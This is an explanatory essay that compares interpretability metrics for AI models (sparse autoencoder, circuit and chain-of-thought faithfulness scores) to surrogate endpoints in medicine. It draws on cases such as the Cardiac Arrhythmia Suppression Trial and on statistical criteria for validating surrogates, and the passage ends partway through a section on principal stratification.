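# When an interpretability metric can stand in for faithfulness at larger scales

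## What is a surrogate endpoint, and how is an interpretability metric like one?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for an outcome that is slow, expensive or hard to observe. The term comes from clinical trials, where researchers often use a laboratory value or a scan instead of survival to judge whether a drug works. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained AI models arrive at their outputs, also rely on substitutes. They want explanations that match what the model computed, but nobody can check that match directly on a large model, so they judge the explanations by a score instead. Since the 1980s, medical statisticians have studied when such substitutions are safe, and their vocabulary fits interpretability closely enough to be useful.

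### The medical idea

An endpoint is the outcome by which researchers judge a treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally approved drugs on clinical endpoints, which the Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank, describes as direct measures of patient benefit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* describes that benefit as how patients feel, function or survive. Statisticians call this kind of outcome the true endpoint. According to the Institute for Progress, extending a trial by a year can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, partly in running costs and partly in lost time as the drug's only seller. A surrogate endpoint is a signal that researchers can measure much sooner and that they expect will predict the true endpoint.

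Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, is an example of a treatment judged by a surrogate endpoint. The true endpoint is cognitive decline, meaning how fast patients lose memory and reasoning. The surrogate is the amount of beta-amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with the disease. In June 2021 the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid, but whether that reduction helped patients was disputed. *Raising the bar for using surrogate endpoints in drug regulation*, by Dawoud, Naci and colleagues, points out that several earlier studies had already given evidence that shrinking the plaques does not predictably delay cognitive impairment.

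*SurroPilot* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating surrogates, defines them as variables, measured after treatment, that should capture an intervention's effect on the outcome doctors care about. One of its cancer examples is the objective response rate, roughly the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, as a surrogate for overall survival, which takes longer to measure. Because the definition concerns effects, amyloid could correlate with memory loss across patients and still fail as a surrogate if removing it had no effect on memory.

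### Faithfulness, plausibility and scores

The outcome that matters in interpretability is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the standard account, in which a faithful explanation accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, uses nearly the same words. An explanation can be anything from a few highlighted words in the input to a diagram of the parts of the network that produced the output.

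Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will differ from what the model did on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn". They objected to a series of papers that each found a counterexample to a method and declared it unfaithful. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree also suits a comparison with medicine, because a treatment can improve an outcome only if that outcome can vary.

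Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights words to show what drove each of a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve. The system is useful but unfaithful, because the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude both human ratings and the success of human users. Confusing plausibility with faithfulness could do damage in a courtroom, where a judge might read a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, find the attached explanation sensible, and take it for the model's actual reasoning.

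A score must also be distinguished from the property it is meant to measure, because many scores are named after that property. A faithfulness score is a number designed to measure faithfulness, and it may fail to do so. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, show how far two such scores can diverge on one sentence from a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They took a small classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, and used four methods to identify the words that mattered to its prediction. To compute sufficiency, they kept only the most important words and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. To compute a second score, they deleted words in order of importance and recorded what fraction they had to remove before the prediction flipped. LIME, a method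 that fits a simple model around a single input, came first of the four on the deletion score and last on sufficiency. A method called word omission came last on the deletion score and first on sufficiency, so at most one of the two scores can have ranked the methods by faithfulness.

That example is a single sentence chosen to make the point, so it does not show how often scores conflict. Sun and co-authors provide broader evidence from language models, which they trained to do better on one faithfulness score for written reasoning before checking the others. Gains did not consistently carry over, and they concluded that the scores capture distinct facets of faithfulness. There are many metrics to compare. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, covering faithfulness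 and other qualities such as simplicity and consistency.

### Three families of metric

Three kinds of explanation matter most for current language models, and each has its own metrics.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. It rewrites each list as a sum of a few feature directions, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. Researchers score an SAE on how closely the rewritten activations match the originals, how few features it uses, and how much of its performance the model keeps when the rewritten activations replace the originals. Good scores don't establish faithfulness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that an SAE may reproduce the activations by a different route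 from the one the model uses, and that a feature with a clear human meaning may play no part in what the model does next.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour, such as completing a repeated phrase. They test it by ablation, replacing part of the model's internal activity with zeros, averages or values from another input to see what changes. Circuit scores measure how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated, or how much is lost when the circuit itself is ablated. Barez and colleagues see a gap here too, because a circuit that suffices on the test examples can miss backup pathways and unusual cases.

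Written explanations include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Scores for these explanations measure how the model's answer changes when researchers alter the reasoning or the input, and whether the text mentions what changed the answer. In one common version, researchers add a hint to the question and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. The stakes are higher than for the other two families because many people already read the chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems treated it as a way of making a model interpretable.

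### The correspondence

Suppose a team replaces one SAE design with another that reproduces the model's activations more closely, and wants to conclude that its account of the model is now more faithful. This inference has the same structure as inferring slower cognitive decline from less amyloid, and the terms correspond as follows.

| Term | Aducanumab | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The drug | A switch from one interpretability method or setting to another |
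| Surrogate endpoint | Amyloid in the brain | The interpretability metric |
| True endpoint | Cognitive decline | Faithfulness |
| Patient | One person with Alzheimer's disease | One explanation |
| Trial | One comparison of the drug with a placebo | One comparison of two methods on one model and task |
| New patient population | People unlike those in the trials | A larger model |

In the patient row, the patient corresponds to the explanation rather than the model, because a new SAE can improve or worsen the explanation but doesn't change the model it describes. Sun's experiments are an exception because the researchers retrained the model itself to score higher. That treatment acted on the model's computation, much as a drug acts on a body, as well as on the explanation.

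The last row matters most for frontier systems. According to *SurroPilot*, a surrogate that works in one group of patients may not work in another, because the groups can differ in their biology and in how the treatment acts. A larger model may likewise do the same task by a different mechanism, so a score that picked out the better explanation in a small model might not do so in the larger one.

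The analogy is weak in one respect. The true endpoint in medicine is usually slow or expensive to measure, but researchers who doubt a surrogate can run a longer trial and count the outcomes. Waiting does not help researchers find out whether an explanation of a large model is faithful.

### Why nobody can simply measure faithfulness

A model's developers can read every weight and activation, but they have no understandable account of what those billions of numbers do together. The computation is unobservable in this sense, because they would need such an account to compare an explanation with it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the problem as circular, since people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would have no use for it. For similar reasons, there is no answer key for training or testing an automatic grader.

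Outputs cannot show whether an explanation is faithful either, because two networks can give the same answers using different algorithms. A person can work out 25 × 16 by long multiplication or by seeing that it equals 4 × 100, and someone who sees only the answer, 400, cannot tell which method they used. An explanation can therefore predict a model's answers perfectly and still be wrong about how the model reached them.

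Ablation is a stronger test because it intervenes inside the model, but several explanations can still fit the same experimental results. Barez and colleagues describe an example in their survey, involving networks trained only to carry out group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues described the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this description was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader explanation that includes them. These were careful studies of simple tasks, and a language model that writes software leaves far more room for competing explanations.

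Compute requirements and limited access make the problem worse as models grow. Training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that span several layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with nine billion parameters, and Barez and colleagues call the step up to frontier models intractable. Researchers outside the companies often cannot inspect a model's internals at all. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) notes that the interfaces to most widely used language models reveal, at best, the probabilities of output words. It examines when an open model can stand in for a closed one and calls the open model a surrogate, whereas a surrogate endpoint is a measure that replaces another measure.

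So researchers test their scores on easier questions. Chan and colleagues measured how often each of six scores ranked the output of a real explanation method above random importance values, reasonably assuming that the real method is usually more faithful. Sufficiency and its counterpart comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's confidence falls when the important words are removed, did best. Passing this test shows that a score can be used to distinguish an explanation from noise, but people use these scores to choose between serious methods, which is much harder.

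### Who has drawn the comparison

The most explicit statement comes from the Surrogate Science Project, which aims to make the validation of proxies its own field. Its GitHub page describes surrogate science as a methodology for high-stakes decisions in which the gold standard is too expensive, too slow or unavailable. Its examples include biomarkers, business indicators and language models that replace human judges. The page lists two surrogacy problems in AI safety. One is the use of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. The other is the faithfulness of chain of thought as a proxy for internal computation.

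Model organisms and chain of thought both fit the table, though neither is in the surrogate row. A model organism is a substitute for the system of interest, as a mouse is for a person, so it belongs with the question of new populations. Chain of thought involves two substitutions. The written reasoning stands in for the computation, and a score, which is the surrogate endpoint, stands in for how well the reasoning does so. The project lists the problems but doesn't work through them, and the software it features on the page concerns biomarkers and drug development.

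In *ATHENA*, a slide deck on the project's site, Manjari Narayan (2024), a quantitative scientist in biomedicine, treats mice, lab-grown tissue and chemical assays as tools that companies use to decide whether to continue with a drug. Narayan says people currently judge these tools by intuition, reliability, metrics that ignore causation, and whether the drugs eventually succeed. Interpretability researchers can judge their scores in all of these ways except the last.

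Other researchers have applied surrogate theory to evaluating AI systems more generally. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues against relying on correlation, because a metric that correlates with its target can stop improving it once developers optimise the metric hard enough. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) takes the medical test that compares effects across many trials and applies it to offline evaluations of language-model products. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, ask when language models can replace human participants in experiments. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, warn that cheap, uncalibrated automated judges can reverse the ranking of the systems they grade.

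Persson and colleagues, and Landesberg and Narayan, propose calibration as the remedy, adjusting the surrogate until it agrees with the real outcome. This requires some cases in which researchers have measured both. A company can get such cases by paying for a few hundred human judgements, but researchers have no equivalent way to measure the faithfulness of an explanation of a large model.

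## How did trusted surrogates fail in medicine?

Medical researchers have several times checked a measure most doctors trusted against real outcomes and found it misleading. The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began testing popular drugs for irregular heartbeats in 1987. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, as doctors expected, but two of them more than doubled the death rate.

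### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats afterwards, in which the heart's lower chambers, the ventricles, contract too early. In the 1980s doctors had good reasons to want to eliminate these beats. Survivors with many of them were unusually likely to die suddenly, and Maloney (1989) notes in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that this held regardless of how well the patient's heart pumped. Doctors also had a plausible mechanism, which the philosophy paper *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts. A ventricle that contracts early has not had time to fill, so it pumps too little blood. Extra beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that kills within minutes unless someone restores the rhythm.

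CAST tested three drugs that suppressed the extra beats: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The FDA had approved encainide and flecainide for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also prescribed them widely for extra beats that seemed harmless. Maloney, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, pointed to the marketing, because advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' potential to cause arrhythmias. The manufacturers estimated that by the spring of 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide. In the US National Institutes of Health's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), Mike Lauer, then a deputy director there, recalls that many doctors thought a trial against placebo would be unethical because they considered it obvious that the drugs worked.

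The sceptics got their trial anyway. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry record, 27 clinical centres set out to randomise 4,400 patients. Candidates had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and felt mild symptoms or none. Each first took the drugs in an open-label phase while the investigators recorded their heartbeats. By the end of March 1989, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had entered this phase, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. The investigators randomly assigned only those 1,727 to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo, with 1,455 in the comparison of encainide or flecainide with placebo and 272 in the comparison of moricizine with placebo.

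This design made CAST an unusually clean test of the surrogate. The investigators randomised only patients in whom they had already seen the drugs suppress the beats, so nobody could blame a bad result on a failure to suppress them. The plan for interim checks was geared more towards detecting benefit than harm. *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, a set of lecture slides by DeMets, lists a boundary for stopping early if the drugs proved beneficial and an "advisory" one for harm.

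In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped both drugs that month. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

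| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given encainide or its placebo | 432 | 425 |
| Patients given flecainide or its placebo | 323 | 318 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

Doctors watching their own patients would probably not have noticed the harm, because patients on the drugs had no more fainting, heart failure or repeat heart attacks than those on placebo.

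Suppression also correlated with survival. Across CAST and its successor trial, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% less risk of fatal arrhythmia or cardiac arrest than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. Adjusting for age, heart function and medical history left most of that gap. Easy suppression was mainly a sign of a healthier heart, but a doctor who compared the two groups might well have concluded that suppression saves lives.

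A small trial tested another drug, lorcainide, in 95 people with suspected heart attacks. After six weeks, 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. The researchers still concluded that lorcainide was an effective antiarrhythmic, because severe arrhythmias appeared in only 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients they could still record at that point, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* uses the trial as a warning about analyses that leave out patients who died or dropped out.

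### After the trial

The trial's government sponsor released the findings to the press before most doctors had heard them. *The New York Times* put them on its front page on 26 April 1989, and frightened patients phoned their doctors. The FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to keep encainide and flecainide for life-threatening arrhythmias. Moricizine had shown no significant excess of deaths by then, so the investigators continued testing it in a second trial of about 1,300 patients. They stopped that trial early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

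At the time nobody knew why the drugs killed people. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) gives the explanation cardiologists now favour. Flecainide slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In muscle that is short of blood, the slowed signal can loop back on itself and start a new, dangerous arrhythmia. Nearly four in five CAST patients had joined within 30 days of their heart attack, and more than a third had received no treatment to reopen their arteries, so many of them probably had heart muscle that was short of blood.

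Karakasis and colleagues also think that doctors drew too broad a lesson from CAST. For more than thirty years, doctors have largely kept flecainide from patients with any structural heart disease, including kinds that CAST did not study. Recent observational studies suggest that some of these patients do well on it. But in one large cohort, patients with obstructed coronary arteries fared worse on drugs of flecainide's class than on the alternative drug sotalol. None of these studies can replace a randomised trial.

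### Four causal patterns

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets sorted failures like this one into four causal patterns. Each departs from an ideal case in which the disease harms the patient, and the treatment helps, only through the surrogate. Fleming later matched several of the patterns to real cases in a talk that the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) summarises.

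The surrogate may not be on the causal path to the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV are less likely to pass the virus to their babies if they have a high count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The drug interleukin-2 raises the count, but according to Fleming, giving it late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission because the CD4 count is not part of how the virus reaches the baby. An interpretability metric would fail this way if longer training made an SAE's features both more faithful and easier to label, and researchers then raised the labelling score by writing better labels, without making the features more faithful.

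A surrogate can also fail when a disease causes harm by several paths and the treatment and surrogate cover only one. Fleming's talk described one such case, which was a proposal and not a completed trial. Some hospital patients carry vancomycin-resistant enterococci, bacteria that live in the gut and can cause dangerous bloodstream infections. A trial that counted those infections would need more than 1,000 patients, so researchers considered counting how often a drug cleared the bacteria from the gut instead. But the bacteria also live on the skin, so a drug that cleared only the gut would look more protective than it was. Similarly, a new circuit-finding method might score better because it recovers more of the components that matter on the test prompts, but still miss the backup pathways that the model uses on other inputs.

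A surrogate can also lead researchers to reject a treatment that works. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers expected gamma-interferon to increase bacterial killing and planned to use that as the trial's endpoint, which would have spared half the children a long trial with three placebo injections a week. They worried that the surrogate might mislead them, so they instead ran a 12-month trial that measured serious infections, which fell by 70%. Bacterial killing had not changed, so they would have abandoned a helpful drug if they had relied on the surrogate. Fleming could only speculate that the drug helped the children's bodies take up antibiotics. Similarly, a score that checks only which parts are in a circuit would give an interpretability method no credit for correctly identifying the order in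 which those parts act.

CAST is Fleming's example of the remaining pattern, in which the treatment also affects the outcome through a path that bypasses the surrogate. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats but separately made the heart more prone to fatal arrhythmias, and this harm outweighed any benefit from the suppression. An SAE would fail similarly if a training change helped it reproduce a model's activations more closely by adding features that the model does not use, so that the explanation got worse as the score rose.

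### Three more treatments that did harm

This last pattern deserves more attention than the others because it occurs often and can reverse the conclusion about a treatment. Statisticians have since formalised this possibility as the surrogate paradox.

Torcetrapib was a drug that raised HDL ("good") cholesterol and lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) describes the trial that ended its development. All 15,067 patients took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and 7,533 of them also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%, which suggested that the drug was working. The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but they stopped the trial after a median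 of 550 days because 6.2% of the torcetrapib group had suffered a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0% of the patients taking atorvastatin alone. The death rate was also higher in the torcetrapib group, at 1.2% compared with 0.8%.

Why this happened is still unclear. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, which seemed to explain the deaths until the investigators found that patients with larger rises had died less often. It also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. If HDL is not on the causal path, that would explain a lack of benefit but not the extra deaths. Those require a harmful effect, which could come from a side effect of this drug or from blocking the protein it was designed to block.

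Doctors had used fluoride for decades to treat osteoporosis, in which bones thin and break, because it increases bone density. In one trial, 202 women with the disease took either fluoride or a placebo for four years. Fluoride raised density in the lower spine by 35%, but the women taking it had 72 fractures outside the spine against 24 on placebo, a difference too large to be explained by chance. They also had more new spinal fractures, 163 against 136, though chance could explain that difference. Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine*, a review of 11 trials with 1,429 participants, also found that fluoride increased density without reducing spinal fractures. After four years, other fractures were 85% more common with fluoride, especially at high doses.

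The likely reason is that fluoride produces bone that is dense but weak. Density is a sensible measure for comparing people whose bone is of similar quality, but fluoride changed the quality. It also raised density in the spine while lowering it by 4% in the shaft of a forearm bone. The case fits the pattern of a treatment with its own path to the outcome, but fluoride also changed what a given density reading meant. This is perhaps the medical failure that should worry interpretability researchers most, because they often develop a score on one kind of explanation and then apply it to a new kind built to score well.

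Fleming's talk included another reversal, with drugs that raise haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. Patients with kidney failure tend to have a low haematocrit, which a standard dose of the drug Epogen partly corrects. A trial tested whether a higher dose, enough to make haematocrit normal, would prevent deaths and heart attacks. Within each arm of the trial, every ten-point rise in haematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised haematocrit by nearly ten points, which by that relationship should have reduced deaths by at least 25%. Instead there were about 30% more deaths, which Fleming attributed at least partly to blood clots.

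These explanations mostly came after the trials. To tell beforehand which pattern threatens a surrogate, researchers would need to know the causes of the disease and everything the treatment does. Fleming called such a complete understanding "almost impossible" for a complex chronic disease. Interpretability researchers also lack a complete understanding of their models, since that is what they want their explanations to provide.

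### A surrogate that held up

Blood pressure has been a much more reliable surrogate. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* lists it as a well-established marker for cardiovascular disease, and Lauer notes that many of the drugs that lower it also prevent strokes, heart attacks or early deaths. The trust in it comes from trials that counted those outcomes directly for several classes of drug. These classes work differently. Diuretics, for instance, make the kidneys shed salt and water, while beta blockers slow the heart. If such different drugs all lower blood pressure and all prevent strokes, the lower pressure is probably what prevents the strokes.

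Even so, Fleming said that ideally he would validate a surrogate separately for each class of treatment. Before torcetrapib, evidence from varied treatments had seemed to support cholesterol as a surrogate too. It is therefore safest to trust blood pressure as a surrogate for new drugs that work like the tested ones.

Recurrence after surgery for early colon cancer has also held up as a surrogate for survival. In an analysis of 18 randomised trials, treatments that delayed or reduced recurrence more also improved survival more. But Fleming commented that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". Using recurrence saves relatively little time, because it comes late in the disease and often leads to death.

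### How good are the surrogates behind drug approvals?

Most approved surrogates have much weaker support. The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 studies in which the FDA tried to validate surrogates for cancer drugs. Only one showed a strong correlation with overall survival. Another study found weak or missing correlations for solid tumours. Outside cancer, a more recent evaluation found that most surrogates used to approve drugs for chronic diseases lacked strong evidence of a link with clinical outcomes.

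These findings do not mean that the drugs are useless. When the correlation is weak, doctors can infer little about survival from the surrogate, but that is different from a reversal like the one in CAST. A missing study is also different from a study that found no link. But the FDA's public table of more than 200 accepted surrogates does not show what evidence supports each one or how strong it is, and companies planning trials treat inclusion as sufficient approval.

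Accepting a surrogate once can also make it easier to accept again. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, after a small trial showed a slight increase in the muscle protein dystrophin. The agency's scientific staff had advised against the approval. The FDA then approved three similar drugs based on increases in the same protein, before any trial had confirmed that raising it helped patients.

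## Why is correlation with the outcome not enough?

A surrogate can correlate with better outcomes across different patients, yet a drug that improves the surrogate can make outcomes worse for the patients who take it. In CAST, patients whose extra heartbeats were easy to suppress died less often, but the drugs that suppressed those beats raised the death rate. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice published criteria that a surrogate should meet before it replaces the true endpoint. They require more than correlation, but they proved hard to verify, and a drug can still improve a surrogate that meets them while harming patients.

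### The Prentice criteria

Prentice started from what researchers want to do with a surrogate, which is to test a treatment. He called a surrogate valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint. The expression $f(T \mid Z)$ stands for the distribution of outcomes among patients on a given treatment. In this notation, the four criteria are:

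- The treatment affects the true endpoint: $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$.
- The treatment affects the surrogate: $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$.
- The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome: $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$.

A correlation establishes only that the surrogate predicts the true endpoint. The requirement that nothing be left over once the surrogate is known is much stricter, and "the no-leftover criterion" is a convenient name for it. To see why it matters, write the outcomes in one treatment group as an average over surrogate values:

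$$f(T \mid Z) = \int f(T \mid S, Z)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS$$

If the no-leftover criterion holds, the treatment appears on the right-hand side only in $f(S \mid Z)$, which describes its effect on the surrogate. So a drug that doesn't change the surrogate can't change the outcome.

A treatment can change a surrogate that meets the no-leftover criterion and still have no effect on the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs showed this with invented data on 1,000 patients, using a surrogate with three levels. The outcome occurs in 20% of patients at the lowest level, 50% at the middle level and 80% at the highest. These rates are the same with or without the treatment, so the surrogate meets the criterion. In the control group, 50 patients are at the lowest level, 300 at the middle and 150 at the highest. The treatment moves patients from the middle level to both of the others, leaving 150 at the lowest,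 100 at the middle and 250 at the highest. The outcome still occurs in 280 of the 500 patients in each group. This cannot happen when the surrogate has only two levels, and the four criteria then guarantee that it meets Prentice's definition.

### Failing to find a leftover effect

The no-leftover criterion is also hard to confirm with real data. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate the problem with a trial of interferon-α for age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which people gradually lose their sight. The true endpoint was the loss of at least three lines on an eye chart after a year. The candidate surrogate was the loss of at least two lines after six months. Interferon was harmful, since 47 of the 87 patients taking it lost at least three lines, compared with 39 of the 103 on placebo.

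The surrogate easily met the other three criteria. Interferon significantly increased both early and later loss, and the odds of later loss were about 19 times as high for patients with early loss as for those without.

A leftover effect would appear as a difference between interferon and placebo patients with the same surrogate value. Among patients without early loss, 9 of 40 on interferon and 9 of 65 on placebo later lost three lines. Among those with early loss, 38 of 47 on interferon and 30 of 38 on placebo did. Combining the two comparisons, Buyse and Molenberghs estimated that interferon multiplied the odds of later loss by 1.44, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

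Given this non-significant result, early loss could have captured all of interferon's effect or none of it. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the leftover odds ratio of roughly 0.7 to 3. That range includes both 1, which would mean no leftover effect, and 1.93, the full effect of interferon before any adjustment. A poor surrogate is even more likely to pass this test in a smaller trial. Researchers therefore have good reason to reject a surrogate when the leftover effect is significant, but they need more than a non-significant result to accept one.

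### The proportion explained

In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for, instead of testing whether it accounts for all of it. Their measure is the proportion explained:

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

Here β is the treatment's effect on the outcome, and β_S is the same effect after adjusting for the surrogate. They would accept a surrogate if the lower end of the confidence interval for this proportion exceeded a chosen threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

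Suppose effects add up and nothing else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. A treatment improves the outcome by 0.5 through the surrogate and by 0.3 directly, so its total effect β is 0.8. Adjusting for the surrogate removes the 0.5 and leaves β_S at 0.3. The proportion explained is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625, which equals 0.5/0.8, the share of the benefit that passes through the surrogate.

If the direct effect is instead a harm of 0.8, the total effect is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the proportion explained is 1 − (−0.8)/(−0.3) = −1.67. This is the surrogate paradox, in which the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment still makes patients worse. A share of −167% is meaningless, because the formula gives a true proportion only when the direct effect and the effect through the surrogate have the same sign.

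| Effect through the surrogate | Direct effect | Total effect | "Proportion" explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 1 |
| +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 | 0.625 |
| +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 | 2.5 |
| +0.5 | −0.49 | +0.01 | 50 |
| +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −1.67 |

The values above 1 are arguably more dangerous than the negative one. A surrogate with a proportion of 2.5 would pass a threshold of 0.75 in a large enough trial, even though the treatment has a harmful side effect that the surrogate doesn't capture.

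The measure is also very imprecise. In the eye trial, the estimate was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients and the same pattern of results, the interval would have been 0.22 to 0.75. Freedman and colleagues calculated that the treatment's effect on the true endpoint should exceed four standard errors for the proportion to be estimated reasonably well. Researchers who already have such clear evidence about the true endpoint have little need for a surrogate.

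Even a strong correlation between a surrogate and an outcome can leave it unclear whether a treatment's effect on one predicts its effect on the other. Buyse and Molenberghs also analysed the number of letters that patients could read. Within treatment groups, the correlation between six months and one year was 0.75, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.82, but the interval for the proportion explained ran from −0.22 to 1.51. The trial provided good evidence about which patients would see badly after a year, but very little about whether the drug's early effect predicted its later one. Buyse and Molenberghs therefore recommended measuring these two relationships separately, which became the basis for validating surrogates across many trials.

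### When something else causes both

The arithmetic above assumed that nothing influences both the surrogate and the outcome. In practice something usually does, such as a patient's general health. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average, but it does not remove this problem, because the adjustment compares patients with equal surrogate values, and the treatment has already changed those values.

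An invented example shows how badly the adjustment can go wrong. A drug raises the surrogate by 1 point, and each point improves the outcome by 0.5. The drug also improves the outcome by 1 directly, so a third of its total effect of 1.5 passes through the surrogate. Each unit of underlying health, which nobody measures, adds 1 point to the surrogate and 2 to the outcome. Chance adds as much variation to the surrogate as health does.

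If a treated patient and an untreated patient have the same surrogate value, the drug gave the treated patient 1 point, so health and chance together must have contributed 1 point less. On average, half of that shortfall is worse health, which lowers the outcome by 2 × 0.5 = 1 and exactly cancels the drug's direct benefit. The leftover effect is zero and the proportion explained is 1, so the surrogate looks perfect. Researchers would also see the outcome rise by 1.5 for each surrogate point, three times the real effect of raising it. They might expect a benefit of 1.5 from any new drug that raises the surrogate by a point. If that drug had the direct harm of 0.8 from the earlier example, it would lower the outcome by 0.3.

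*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions under which a harmful drug meets the no-leftover criterion exactly. In the paper's example, the drug raises the surrogate by 1 point, which improves the outcome by 1, but it also directly worsens the outcome by 2. A hidden factor that raises the surrogate and worsens the outcome cancels the leftover effect. Patients with higher surrogate values have worse outcomes in this example, so the trial data would give a warning, but someone who relied instead on laboratory evidence that raising the surrogate is beneficial would not see it.

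Researchers could correct for the common causes if they had measured them all. *Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) says this is especially difficult for surrogates, because scientists often understand candidate biomarkers too poorly to know which variables to adjust for.

### Principal stratification

In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a method that avoids adjusting for something the treatment has changed. They sort patients by the surrogate value each would have with the treatment and the value each would have without it. Patients with the same pair of values form a principal stratum. The pair is a fixed characteristic, like age, so randomisation balances each stratum between the treatment groups. A difference in outcomes between the groups within a stratum is therefore an effect of the treatment.

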